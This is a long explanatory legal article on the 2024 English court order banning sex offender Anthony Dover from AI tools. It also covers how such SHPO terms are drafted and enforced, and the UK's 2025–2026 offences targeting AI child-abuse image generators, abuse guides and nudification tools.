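# The Anthony Dover case: a 2024 English court ban on using AI tools, and the UK response to AI-made child abuse images

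## What the court ordered, and what is known about the case

In February 2024, Poole magistrates' court, on the south coast of England, banned Anthony Dover, a convicted sex offender, from using artificial intelligence (AI) tools for five years. His offence was making more than 1,000 indecent images of children. The ban was part of a sexual harm prevention order (SHPO), a court order in England and Wales that restricts what a person may do in order to protect the public from sexual harm. Breaking an SHPO is a crime. The case became public that April. By then, offenders were using image generators (AI models that produce pictures from a written description or another picture) to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse of children.

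Almost everything known about the case comes from one Guardian article by Shanti Das, "Sex offender banned from using AI tools in landmark UK case". Other outlets and at least one law firm retold the story, and some changed it. Most importantly, some wrote that Dover had created the images with AI, which the public record does not establish.

### The sentence and the order

Das drew on records of the sentencing hearing at Poole, according to NDTV's *UK Sex Offender Banned From Using AI Tools Amid Deepfakes Threat*. The court fined Dover £200. Boing Boing's *UK court bans convicted sex offender from using generative AI* (2024) adds that he received a community order, a sentence served outside prison under conditions. The court also imposed the SHPO, an ancillary order, which a court attaches to a sentence to prevent future harm.

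The full text of the order is not in circulation. The longest fragment, printed in the Irish Legal News article *England*, states that Dover must not "use, visit or access… AI creating tools". The order names one product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. It allows Dover to use AI tools if the police give him specific permission first.

Press accounts say the ban covers text-to-image generators and nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Those examples seem to be The Guardian's explanation rather than the court's wording. Irish Legal News interprets the ban as also covering text generators, and Boing Boing interprets it as covering all generative AI, for any purpose. The phrase they are interpreting, "AI creating tools", has no settled meaning in law or computing, which makes the ban hard to obey or enforce.

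The court's reasons for choosing these words are unknown. It appears to have published none, which is normal because magistrates usually explain a sentence aloud and issue no written judgment. The German technology site Heise reports that there are no further details about the case. The order may single out Stable Diffusion because paedophiles had reportedly used it to create realistic CSAM, as NDTV mentions, but this is a guess about the court's thinking.

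### Whether AI played a part in the offence

According to Heise, the Guardian did not know whether Dover had used AI tools in his offences or whether the court was only worried that he might use them later. Irish Legal News also calls the point unclear. Boing Boing, however, stated as fact that he had created the images with Stable Diffusion, and The Decoder's *UK cracks down on deepfake abuse with court ruling and new law* said that he had "generated" them. Neither offers any evidence beyond the article it was retelling. By contrast, a solicitor's note, Holder (2024), *Sexual Harm Prevention Orders (SHPO)*, described a defendant who had possessed the images and did not mention him creating any.

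The confusion probably has two causes. An SHPO governs future conduct, so a court can forbid something the offender has never done, but an order that names an image generator suggests that the man had been using it. The name of the offence is also misleading. Under English criminal law, a man convicted of making 1,000 images may only have downloaded them, but most readers would assume he created them.

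The *Protection of Children Act 1978* at first made it an offence only to take, distribute or advertise indecent photographs of children. Parliament added the words "or to make" in 1994. In *Bowden, R v* (1999), the Court of Appeal had to decide what those words covered. The defendant had downloaded indecent photographs from the internet for his own use, stored them and printed some. The prosecution did not allege that he had created any image visually different from those that already existed.

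His barrister argued that Parliament had added "make" to cover composite pictures assembled on a computer, so the word either did not apply to ordinary photographs or meant "create" and excluded mere copying. The Court of Appeal rejected both readings. It gave the word its dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about", and reasoned that saving or printing an image creates a new copy. It also accepted the prosecution's argument that the Act aims to stop the spread of such images as well as their first creation, and that someone who downloads a picture from abroad adds to the material in the United Kingdom. The court upheld the convictions but took a much less serious view of the conduct, and replaced the prison sentences with a twelve-month conditional discharge.

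Later courts widened the meaning of "making" an image to include opening an email attachment and displaying an image on a screen, according to *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the guidance that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, gives its lawyers. Those decisions were about twenty years old when Dover was sentenced. The guidance says prosecutors favour the charge because making is easier to prove than possession. To prove possession, they must show that the accused could still access the image, which is hard once he has deleted it, whereas to prove making they need only show that he knowingly brought it onto the device. The maximum sentence is ten years for making and five for simple possession, according to JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors. Prosecutors now seldom use the separate possession offence, so "making" is the usual charge against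 people who view and collect this material.

A charge of making a large number of indecent images can still refer to downloading. In the National Archives' *Pinkerton, R. v*, a 2017 appeal, one count alleged that a man had made 550 indecent images in under three months, and the judgment states that this meant downloading. In a judgment reproduced by Crimeline (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the offence covers both simple downloading and the "much more serious creation or production of images".

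The charge does not distinguish downloading an image from creating one, but the sentencing guideline does, so the sentence in the Dover case offers a clue about which he did. The guideline treats simple downloading as possession and creating an image as production, which is more serious. In *Bateman, R. v* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a downloaded image can become a production once the offender has altered it into something different. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*, a note on the July 2024 appeal R v Jaycock, shows how much this classification can affect the sentence. The court had sentenced digitally altered images as production, which meant a starting point of six years in prison for category A, the most serious category of image. The lowest starting point in the guideline is a high-level community order, according to the CPS guidance.

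Dover received a community order from a magistrates' court, which has limited powers of imprisonment and can send more serious cases to the Crown Court. Both the sentence and the court fit downloading better than producing 1,000 images with AI. This is weak evidence, because the press accounts do not give the category of the images, his plea or any mitigation, and a court may depart from the guideline where justice requires it. The naming of Stable Diffusion, on the other hand, suggests that AI was involved. Both explanations could also be true, because a person who downloads an AI-made image that somebody else produced has also "made" it.

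### The law on AI-made images in February 2024

Whichever version is right, the images would have been illegal. The 1994 amendment that added "make" also extended the Act to pseudo-photographs, which it defined as images, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appear to be photographs. The definition depends on how the image looks, not on what software produced it or whether the child in it exists, so it covered the photorealistic output of image generators nearly thirty years before most people had heard of them. Under the Act's *Interpretation* section, stored data that a computer can convert into a photograph also counts, so the image does not have to be printed.

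CPS lawyers ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, they should prosecute it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph, and the guidance confirms that good AI-made images can pass this test. A case from 2000 showed a limit to the definition. Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph* describes how magistrates in Bristol convicted a man over two pieces of photographs that he had taped together. The conviction was overturned because an object that is plainly two bits of paper does not appear to be a photograph.

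Images that fail the test because they look like drawings, cartoons or obvious computer graphics may fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The Act made it an offence to possess a prohibited image, which is a non-photographic sexual image of a child. This offence is narrower because the image must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, while an indecent photograph need only be indecent. The Act's chapter on *Images of children* expressly excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, so no picture can fall under both offences.

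Images on either side of this boundary can involve real victims. Police and prosecutors encountered this in the case of Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in August 2024. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes the content in that investigation as seemingly "cartoon" and unrealistic, but stresses that real victims were behind it. The Crown Prosecution Service charged Nelson with 11 further offences on 27 February 2024, the same month as the Dover order. It stated publicly that he had used AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images and that he admitted earning around £5,000 from sales over 18 months, but nothing comparable is on record about Dover.

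At the time, the law made it an offence to make, share or keep AI-made child abuse images. Offences aimed at the tools used to make them came later.

### Reactions, other prosecutions and the claim to be first

When the story broke, the CPS told reporters that it will ask a court for conditions where it perceives "an ongoing risk to children's safety", and that these "may involve prohibiting use of certain technology". In this general statement about future risk, the CPS neither confirmed nor denied that Dover had used AI. The statement suggests that prosecutors would not treat past use as a precondition for such a ban.

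Days earlier, the government had announced a new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, fake images of real people, without consent. The new offence concerned images of adults, since making equivalent images of children had been a crime since 1994. NDTV and The Decoder both reported the announcement alongside Dover's case, so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the new offence filled a gap his case had exposed.

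Worry about AI-made CSAM had been growing since the previous autumn, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK charity that finds, assesses and removes such material online, warned that some of it had become too realistic for trained analysts to distinguish from real photographs. Confirmed cases were still few. The IWF assessed 375 reports over the year from April 2023 and found criminal AI-generated images in 70 of them, according to *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'*.

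In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, the Guardian reported the order alongside several other prosecutions. One defendant had indicated a guilty plea to making and distributing indecent pseudo-photographs. His bail conditions barred him from a Japanese photo-sharing platform where he had allegedly sold artificial abuse images. That February, a court had convicted a 17-year-old from north-east Wales of making hundreds of pseudo-photographs, including 93 images and 42 videos in category A. At least six more people had appeared in court on pseudo-photograph charges over the previous year.

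Prosecutors used the 1994 wording in these cases, but the cases are poor evidence of how much AI offending there was. A pseudo-photograph can be made with ordinary editing software or an image generator, and "making" one can mean downloading it. Only the bail case, which involved alleged sales of artificial imagery, gives much information about where the pictures came from. Boing Boing notes that The Guardian acknowledged a lack of clear data on how widespread AI-generated images were.

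The case made the news because the ban was reported to be a first. The Guardian called it the first known case of its kind, and Irish Legal News described "what is believed to be the first restriction of its kind". In late May, Holder wrote without qualification that no UK sentencing court had imposed such a prohibition before. The evidence supports only the qualified claim, and even that is weaker than it sounds, because magistrates make SHPOs in routine hearings that reporters seldom attend, and there is no public register of their terms. An older order could also have had much the same effect without mentioning AI. As Holder points out, an SHPO can restrict access to the internet, and a person who may not go online cannot use an online image generator.

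A magistrates' court binds no other court, so the ruling did not set a legal precedent, although The Decoder called it "precedent-setting". Other prosecutors and magistrates may still borrow its wording. Heise reports that technology conditions had until then mostly stopped offenders from browsing in private mode or deleting their browsing history. Those conditions let offenders keep using the software but preserved a record for the police to inspect. The order against Dover bans him from using a whole class of software and lets the police decide when he may use any of it again.

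## How a court decides, words and enforces a ban on AI tools

The Poole magistrates banned Dover from using AI tools under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, which lets a court forbid an offender from doing anything it describes in an SHPO, provided the restriction is necessary. They therefore needed no law specific to AI, even though no such term had been reported before. Conditions in the Act and a line of appeal decisions about computers and the internet limit what a court can forbid, but none of those decisions concerns AI.

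### From conviction to order

A court can make an SHPO when it sentences someone for any crime listed in Schedule 3 or Schedule 5 to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Schedule 3 contains most sexual offences, including making indecent images of children, and Schedule 5 covers other crimes, such as murder and theft, according to the CPS's *Rape and Sexual Offences* guidance. The prosecution does not have to apply for the order, according to the Sentencing Council's *Sexual harm prevention order on conviction*. The police can also ask magistrates for an SHPO in separate proceedings under the 2003 Act. The Act's section on the effect of *SHPOs* puts almost the same limits on the terms and length of these orders as apply to those made at sentencing.

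After a conviction, a court can make an order only if it finds the order necessary to protect the public from sexual harm, which the Sentencing Act defines as physical or psychological harm from further Schedule 3 offences. In *R v Smith & Ors* (2011), a case on the SHPO's predecessor, the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be real rather than remote. The magistrates therefore had to consider how likely Dover was to commit more such offences, rather than the general dangers of AI.

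Each term must pass the same test of necessity. As far as practicable, the terms must also avoid interfering with the offender's religious beliefs and his usual hours of work or study. The prosecutor should get a draft order from the police, check it and serve it at least two business days before the hearing. This often does not happen. The judges in *Smith* complained of hasty drafts that reached the court almost as an afterthought. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Simon Dalziel Garnett* (2025), the prosecution's sentencing note had covered the proposed order in four words, "SHPO pending for today". At a hearing like that, the court can approve an unusual term without anyone examining it.

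Since November 2022 courts have also been able to order an offender to do things, such as attend a treatment programme. Before imposing most requirements of this kind, a court must hear evidence about enforceability from whoever will supervise compliance. The Act does not require such evidence for a prohibition like the Dover order, so the magistrates could make it without hearing from anyone about how the police would enforce it.

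An SHPO must last at least five years or run indefinitely, with a separate rule for bans on foreign travel. Dover's five years were therefore the minimum, and the court could not have limited the AI ban to a year or two to see how the technology developed. Longer orders need justification. In *R v Jason Broadstock* (2026), the Court of Appeal cut an indefinite order to ten years because the judge had given no reasons for it and none were apparent from the facts.

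Either the offender or the police can ask a court to vary, renew or discharge an order. The court can narrow the terms at any time, but during the first five years it can discharge the order only if both the offender and the chief officer of police consent. Under the CPS guidance, a variation needs a change of circumstances, and an offender who objects to the original wording should appeal. The offender must obey a term until a court changes it. If he breaches a term that a court later removes, he cannot rely on the removal in mitigation.

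The maximum sentence for breaching an SHPO without reasonable excuse is five years in prison, the same as for simple possession of indecent images. Someone who breaches a badly worded term can therefore face as long a sentence as someone who possesses such images.

### What the Court of Appeal requires of the terms

*Smith* established that courts should not ban offenders from the internet altogether. The judges pointed out that, in the past, nobody would have banned a man from owning any printed material because he kept illegal pictures in books. They also rejected a milder wording that allowed internet use only for work, study, job-hunting, shopping and lawful recreation. Read literally, it would have stopped a man checking the weather forecast or sending in a meter reading, and nobody could predict what else people would be doing online before the order expired. The court preferred to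 let offenders use the internet if they kept their browsing history and showed it to the police on request. It also required terms that a defendant could understand without legal advice and would be at no real risk of breaching by accident.

Six years later the Court of Appeal updated this guidance in *R v Parsons and Morgan* (2017). Prohibitions must be effective, clear and realistic, and "readily capable of simple compliance and enforcement". They must also be proportionate overall, tailored to the facts and not oppressive. Morgan's order had allowed him online only in public places or under the supervision of a police or probation officer. Because he could not send an email from home without an officer present, the judges treated the order as a blanket ban despite its exceptions, and replaced it.

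The order against Parsons had allowed him to use devices only with police-approved monitoring software. The court feared that, because police time was so short, this condition could become a ban "by the backdoor". It also had expert evidence that phones and computers use cloud storage and encryption by default, so an offender could break a general ban on either by leaving the default settings unchanged. The new terms applied to storage and software that an offender added himself, and exempted whatever was "intrinsic to the operation of the device".

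The court applied the same reasoning soon after the Dover order, in R v Dewey. Peters (2024), in *Sexual Harm Prevention Orders*, explains that the judges removed terms requiring police-approved software on every device and prior written permission for cloud storage, and went back to the 2017 wording. Prosecution counsel told them she had seen at least 50 different wordings for restrictions on internet devices. The judges had no evidence that changes in technology had made the standard terms outdated, but thought the time might be approaching for a court to review them with new expert help.

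A restriction must also relate to how the person offended. In *R v Catherine Pearl* (2025), the Court of Appeal struck out every internet term imposed on a teacher who had abused a pupil, because her offending had nothing to do with the internet. Garnett had filmed his guests with hidden cameras, so the court removed the terms on internet use but kept two on storing digital images.

These decisions would matter to Dover if his offence involved no AI, which is possible. His lawyers could cite *Pearl* and the warning in *Smith* against imposing prohibitions "just in case" a defendant commits a different kind of offence. The prosecution could reply that creating an indecent image with AI is the same offence as downloading one, committed by another method. That is a fair argument for banning image generators, but a much weaker one for banning software that only writes text.

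Preventive terms can apply even to someone with no sexual convictions. In *David Noel v Chief Constable of Dorset Police* (2022), the High Court upheld restrictions in an order from Poole on such a man's devices and internet use, because there was some evidence of worrying internet searches. The judge found the terms proportionate and noted that the man did not need authorisation before using a device or going online. Dover, by contrast, needs permission before he can use any tool that the AI term covers.

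### Testing the Dover wording

The published parts of the order, as printed in Scottish Legal News, forbid Dover to "use, visit or access" AI generation tools, including Stable Diffusion, without permission. The full order may contain definitions that change what these parts prohibit.

The reference to Stable Diffusion is reasonably clear to Dover and to a police officer, but the general phrase is not. Its ordinary meaning covers chatbots, because they create text and many also create pictures. Yet a chatbot that helps someone write a job application has no obvious connection with indecent images, and it is hard to see why banning it would be necessary.

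When someone removes a stranger from a holiday picture, their phone's photo editor may use AI to create the missing part of the image. It is unclear whether that makes the editor, or the phone, an AI creating tool.

Search engines that generate their own answers are a bigger problem, because users receive AI-generated text without asking for it. The order covers visiting and accessing as well as using, so a man could breach it by looking up a bus time. He would probably have a reasonable excuse, and prosecutors might never charge him. But the appeal judges want courts to remove that risk when they draft the order, so that nobody has to depend on a prosecutor's good sense. They found the same problem in general bans on cloud storage and encryption.

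In early 2024 most people could avoid generative AI by staying away from a few websites and apps. As companies build it into phones, search engines and office software, a ban with the same wording prohibits more everyday activities, and no court has decided that the extra restriction is necessary.

There is still a reasonable case for broad wording. New image generators appear constantly, and an offender could obey a narrow ban by switching to an equivalent product. *Parsons and Morgan* requires terms to be effective as well as clear. The police can also permit harmless uses, so in theory a broad ban need not stop an offender from using a chatbot or search engine harmlessly.

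Much then depends on the police. The fragments give no criteria for granting permission and no deadline for a reply, so one officer might approve a workplace chatbot that another would refuse. If Dover's employer added an AI feature to the software its staff use, he might have to stop work until the police replied. This is close to the indirect ban that worried the Court of Appeal in 2017. Courts still use permission clauses, however. In *R v Callum Powell* (2026), a judge at Brighton Magistrates Court required the offender to get written police agreement before using any social network, and the defence did not object.

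If Dover appealed, the ban on Stable Diffusion would probably survive, provided the magistrates had evidence linking image generation to the risk he posed. The words "AI creating tools" probably would not survive, at least without a definition.

### Three narrower drafts

A court could narrow the ban by naming products, by limiting it to image generation, or by limiting it to sexual or child-related output.

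A ban that lists named products is the easiest to obey, and breaches of it are the easiest to prosecute. It is also the first to go out of date, and it may ban too much if one of the products is a general chatbot. The Brighton order has a term on software that hides a user's internet address. The term describes what the software does and then gives examples, so it still works when new products appear. The same approach would suit image generators, as long as the description was clear without the examples.

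A ban on using AI to generate or alter pictures and video suits an offender whose crime concerned images. It would still allow him to use text chatbots and written search answers, and a court could let him use a chatbot for text while forbidding its image functions. The ban would also cover his phone's photo editor unless the court adopted the exemption for functions intrinsic to the device. Under that exemption, he could use built-in functions to make pictures, and the police would have to rely on inspections to detect this.

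A ban on using AI to produce sexual images, or any image of a child, would interfere least with everyday life. But much of what it banned would already be a crime. In *Smith* the court removed a term against touching children partly because prosecutors could already charge any touching that was an offence. Sexual images of adults can be lawful, so the court would need evidence that making them was likely to lead this offender to further crimes. The ban on images of children would need an exception for innocent pictures, or he could break it by retouching a photograph of a niece's birthday party. This type of ban would also do the least to prevent harm, because he would not breach it until he had made an image.

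Of the three, the ban on image generation fits the case law best. A court could soften it further by copying the standard term on cloud storage. The offender would then have to tell the police within three days of opening an account with an image generator, keep a record of what he made and show it to them on request. This would avoid the problem of uneven permission, but it would allow some use that a ban would prevent, and for some offenders that risk would be too great. Parliament has since legislated separately against tools made to produce abuse images, so an SHPO term matters mostly for general-purpose software.

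### Supervision and breach

A ban works only if the police can find out what the offender does with his devices. Under the standard terms, which the CPS guidance reproduces, he must tell the police within three days of acquiring a device that can go online. The device must keep a browsing history, and he must not delete it or use private browsing. He must show the device to an officer on request and let the police install monitoring software. Officers also make unannounced visits.

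Police can use these terms to detect AI offending even when the terms don't mention AI. In September 2025 monitoring software on the device of Adam Evans, a registered sex offender from Harlow, alerted officers that he had accessed indecent images through an AI app. When officers searched his home, they also found a device that he had never declared. Essex Police report that they found 13 realistic pseudo-photographs, and that he admitted nine counts of making indecent images. In May 2026 the court sentenced him to four years in prison and a further three years on extended licence.

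That second discovery points to the main weakness of inspection, which is that it can miss devices the police do not know about, records that no longer exist and activity that leaves no trace in a browsing history. Missing records can be a clue. When Sussex Police made an unannounced visit in April 2026, they noticed two months of history missing from a man's phone, and he eventually admitted to having another phone. Because AI is built into ordinary software, even a complete history may show that someone opened a search engine but not whether he wanted the links or the AI-written answer.

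Sentences for breaching an order vary widely. In July 2026 a man received a community order and an £80 fine for installing a browser and a virtual private network (VPN), which can conceal a user's internet address, on a television streaming device, according to Cambrian News' *Aberystwyth man fined for breaching sexual harm prevention order* (2026). Devon & Cornwall Police's *Prison for Cornwall sex offender caught with forbidden dark web tablet* reports that another man received three years and two months in prison for five breaches. Officers had found a tablet hidden under his duvet, and he had seven earlier convictions for breaching his order.

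A single device setting can be enough to breach an order. Cambrian News' *Llandysul man admits breaching sexual harm prevention order* (2026) reports that another man admitted breaching his order by having a device that deleted its internet history after three days. An offender subject to a term like Dover's therefore has good reason to worry about the AI features on his phone.

### Whether other courts copied the AI term

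No later order that names AI has come to light, nor has an appeal ruling on one. Such orders may exist, since courts rarely publish the full text of an SHPO. Hugh Nelson received 18 years in October 2024 for offences that included making abuse images with AI, but the terms of any order against him are unconfirmed.

James Castell would have been an obvious candidate for an AI ban, because Sussex Police found text-to-image software on his devices and evidence that he had distributed an AI-made indecent image. In December 2025 he received a suspended prison sentence and a ten-year SHPO. The police say the order controls his use of digital devices and his access to children, but they mention no condition about AI. Essex Police do not report one in the Harlow case either.

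The Powell case is the most informative because the court published all eight prohibitions. In July 2026 the judge gave Powell a suspended sentence and a five-year SHPO on terms that the prosecution had proposed. None of the prohibitions mentions AI, although Powell had told the police that he had used a nudification tool. Six closely follow the wording from *Parsons and Morgan*, one restricts software that hides his internet address, and one restricts social networks and chat sites.

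The most likely explanation is habit, since prosecutors start from the suggested terms in the CPS guidance, which do not mention AI, and the Court of Appeal has repeatedly directed judges back to similar wording. Those terms give the police a way to discover AI use, as they did in Harlow, but do not forbid it. Unlike Dover, Powell may therefore use a lawful image generator on a declared device without asking anyone.

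## Outlawing tools made to produce abuse images

An SHPO applies to only one offender. When the Poole magistrates made Dover's order, AI-made abuse images were already illegal, but no criminal law specifically banned anyone else from owning an image generator adapted to produce them. Parliament created an offence covering such tools in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the offence was still not in force four months later.

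### Why the older law missed the models

Offenders adapt ordinary AI models to produce abuse images and sell the adapted models to other offenders at a significant profit, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published that May. Some of these models imitate real children. The IWF found an anonymous webpage linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims.

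The charity assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% according to the factsheet. That percentage implies only 13 videos the year before, so the count is a better guide to the scale of the problem.

Prosecutors could already charge anyone who used an adapted model to make abuse images. Someone who sold such a model but kept no images was harder to prosecute. Prosecutors might have accused him of assisting his customers' crimes, but they would have had to prove what he intended or believed about those crimes. They might also have argued that the model was itself an indecent photograph, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers stored data that a computer can convert into one. But a model generates a new picture on request rather than opening one already in the file. In May 2026,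 the government considered the models still legal.

### What section 72 covers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt anything "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use, known in the Act as a CSA image-generator. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone has used it to produce an image.

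The Act defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. Electronic information includes the file that contains a model. It also includes an add-on that produces nothing by itself, because facilitating the creation of images is enough. A service includes a website that produces abuse images on request without giving its customers any software. A customer probably does not "possess" the website, but he commits the older offence of making an indecent image when he knowingly obtains one from it.

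"CSA images" means indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children and, with a narrow exception, prohibited images. The Scottish offence, in section 74, does not cover prohibited images, so it does not apply to a tool adapted only to draw abuse cartoons.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for making an indecent image. A person who adapts a model and sells it to hundreds of offenders therefore faces a lower maximum than a customer who makes one picture with it. This may matter less in practice, because someone who adapts a model may well have made images with it too. Companies can also commit the offence, and a director who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too.

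### What the accused must prove

Under the section, someone accused of possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. In English law, he normally has to show that this is more likely than not. The prosecution does not have to prove that he knew. Honest ignorance is not enough if there were obvious warning signs, such as the description on the download page.

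A person accused of possession has another defence if he proves that he never asked for the tool and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is open to someone accused of making or adapting a tool, presumably because he would know what it was for.

Other defences protect people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have defences for their own work. The section has no general defence for research. An academic who obtained an adapted model to study it would have to show that the work was meant to prevent or investigate crime, or get permission under the separate technology testing defence.

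Internet companies do not commit the offence by merely carrying other people's data. A company that stores users' files, such as a website for sharing AI models, is also exempt if it did not know that a file contained a CSA image-generator and removed the file promptly on finding out.

### Guides and online services

Section 75 extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", in force since 2015. A manual is any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. According to the factsheet, the offence excluded guidance on making pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover most guidance on making abuse images with AI. In March 2023 the IWF discovered that offenders had widely shared a guide of this kind, written for a mainstream image generator, on dark web forums.

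The amended offence covers advice on creating any indecent photograph, pseudo-photograph or prohibited image of a child. Its maximum sentence remains three years. A person with a legitimate reason for possessing such a guide has a defence, unlike someone who possesses a CSA image-generator.

Section 77 makes it an offence to provide, maintain or moderate an internet service, control access to its content or help people share content on it, with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Under this section, the prosecution must prove the intention, so a company that does not know what its users are doing commits no offence.

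Prosecutors already charge the administrators of abuse sites, usually with indecent-image offences. The government says a specific offence will better match the seriousness of what they do. Its ten-year maximum is no higher than the one for making an indecent image, so the practical gain is probably in what prosecutors have to prove. They can build the case on the defendant's work for the site and his intention, without linking him to particular images.

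### Three items, and the position of developers

Suppose the police find three items on a laptop: an unmodified general-purpose image generator, a version adapted to produce abuse images, and a written guide to producing them.

The unmodified generator is lawful under section 72 because its developer made it to produce pictures in general, not "for use for" producing abuse images, even though somebody could use it that way. If the laptop's owner has created such an image with it, he has committed the older offence of making an indecent image, but possessing the software is still legal.

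The adapted version is a CSA image-generator. Anyone who made, supplied or possesses it commits an offence unless they have a defence.

The guide falls under section 75. If it is a computer file, it may also fall under section 72, because it is information in electronic form and its author wrote it to facilitate the creation of CSA images. On that literal reading, the maximum sentence for possessing it rises from three years to five, and the author and distributor are guilty of making and supplying it. A court might reject this reading, since section 75 would add little if every electronic guide counted as a CSA image-generator.

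The Scottish offence expressly covers guidance on committing the new image-generator offence, but section 75 does not mention such guidance. If a guide explains only how to adapt a model, prosecutors in England and Wales would have to argue that it is about creating images, which is plausible because that is the purpose of adapting the model.

The Act prohibits making a tool for producing abuse images and has no exemption for developers. A developer who builds an image generator for that purpose is guilty, even if he never adapts anyone else's model. The government's factsheet is therefore too broad when it says that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who adapt models specifically to create CSAM. Its list of prohibited acts leaves out making a tool.

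The words "for use for" mean the promise holds for developers whose general-purpose models other people misuse. A harder case is a company that sells a generator of sexual images, learns that many customers use it to make images of children, and keeps updating it. The section does not require abuse images to be the tool's only or main purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that the company now makes it partly for those customers. On the better reading, knowing about misuse is not the same as making a tool for it, but no court has decided the point.

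An order like Dover's therefore still restricts conduct that section 72 does not. Stable Diffusion in its ordinary form remains lawful for the public, but Dover may not use it without police permission. Breaching such an order by opening an ordinary image generator carries the same five-year maximum sentence as possessing a tool built to produce abuse images, although the actual sentences would probably be very different.

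### Registration and SHPOs after a conviction

A section 72 conviction puts someone on the sex offenders register only if the sentence is at least 12 months in prison. People on the register must give the police their personal details and keep them up to date. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence, with this threshold, to Schedule 3 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which lists the offences that lead to registration.

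The threshold does not limit SHPOs. Courts use the same list to decide whether they can make one, but the Sentencing Act 2020 requires them to disregard conditions in Schedule 3 about how the offender was sentenced. A court could fine someone under section 72 and still impose an SHPO if it thought one necessary, and the offender would then have to register for as long as the order lasted. The threshold therefore matters mainly for people who receive a short or non-custodial sentence and no SHPO.

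### Fake images of adults and nudification tools

Parliament dealt with fake intimate images of adults separately, and those offences came into force sooner. In April 2024 the government announced an offence that it planned to include in the Criminal Justice Bill, but the Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Parliament later passed a new version of the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new offence came into force on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

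It is now an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Holder explains that the term means an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but is not real, or is only partly real. *Other provision about use of, or access to, data* sets out the requesting offence, which applies if the person in the image does not consent to the request and the requester does not reasonably believe that they do.

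Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* outlaws making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply nudification tools, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Unlike section 72, it does not outlaw possession, so Callum Powell, who told the police he had used a nudification tool, would not have committed this offence just by having or using it.

Suppliers, however, have less room for argument under section 99. A court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for use in creating fake intimate images. A company that fails this test has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. Section 72 contains neither rule, which supports the view that Parliament did not mean it to catch suppliers who were merely careless.

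On 15 October 2026, the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, its guidance for police on section 99. It is non-statutory and addressed to chief officers, so it cannot change how a court interprets the offence.

Section 99 does not cover tools made only to produce fake nudes of children, because the definition of a purported intimate image is limited to adults. Section 72 covers those tools, but until it comes into force, supplying them is not a specific offence, even though supplying software for faking nudes of adults is. Most nudification tools probably work on pictures of adults too, so section 99 may still apply to many of their suppliers.

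### When the offences start

Most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not take effect until ministers choose a date. Under its commencement rules, the Secretary of State sets the date for sections 72, 75 and 77 by regulations. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide when their own versions of the image-generator offence start, so it could begin at different times across the UK. The first regulations brought section 99 into force on 29 June 2026. A few days later, the law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), told police forces to expect more regulations in stages.

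| Provision | What it outlaws | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 138 | Creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults without consent | 6 February 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Making or supplying nudification tools | 29 June 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying CSA image-generators | Not in force in August 2026; no later date known |
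| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 75 | Possessing guides to creating CSA images | Not in force in August 2026; no later date known |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 77 | Running or moderating services to facilitate child sexual abuse | Not in force in August 2026; no later date known |

No later regulations bringing sections 72, 75 or 77 into force have been found. On 9 November, Jill Powell reported in *MOJ circular* that other offences in the Act had come into force, including some on child abduction and pornography. She did not list the new offences on abuse-image tools, guides and services. This is weak evidence that they were not yet in force, because the circular she was summarising covered only certain sections.

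Until section 72 comes into force, police who find an adapted model must look for images or evidence of another crime. After that, anyone who still has such a model will be committing an offence, even if they obtained it years earlier, unless they have a defence or the regulations exempt them.

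## Checking AI models and policing platforms

The criminal law punishes people after they have made an image or a tool. Parliament and Ofcom have also tried to act earlier, by allowing authorised people to test AI models for illegal output and by telling online platforms to look for the images.

### How much AI-made material the IWF has found

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that AI-made abuse videos rose 26,385%, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. An earlier IWF release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, counted 3,440 videos for 2025, so some accounts give the rise as 26,362%.

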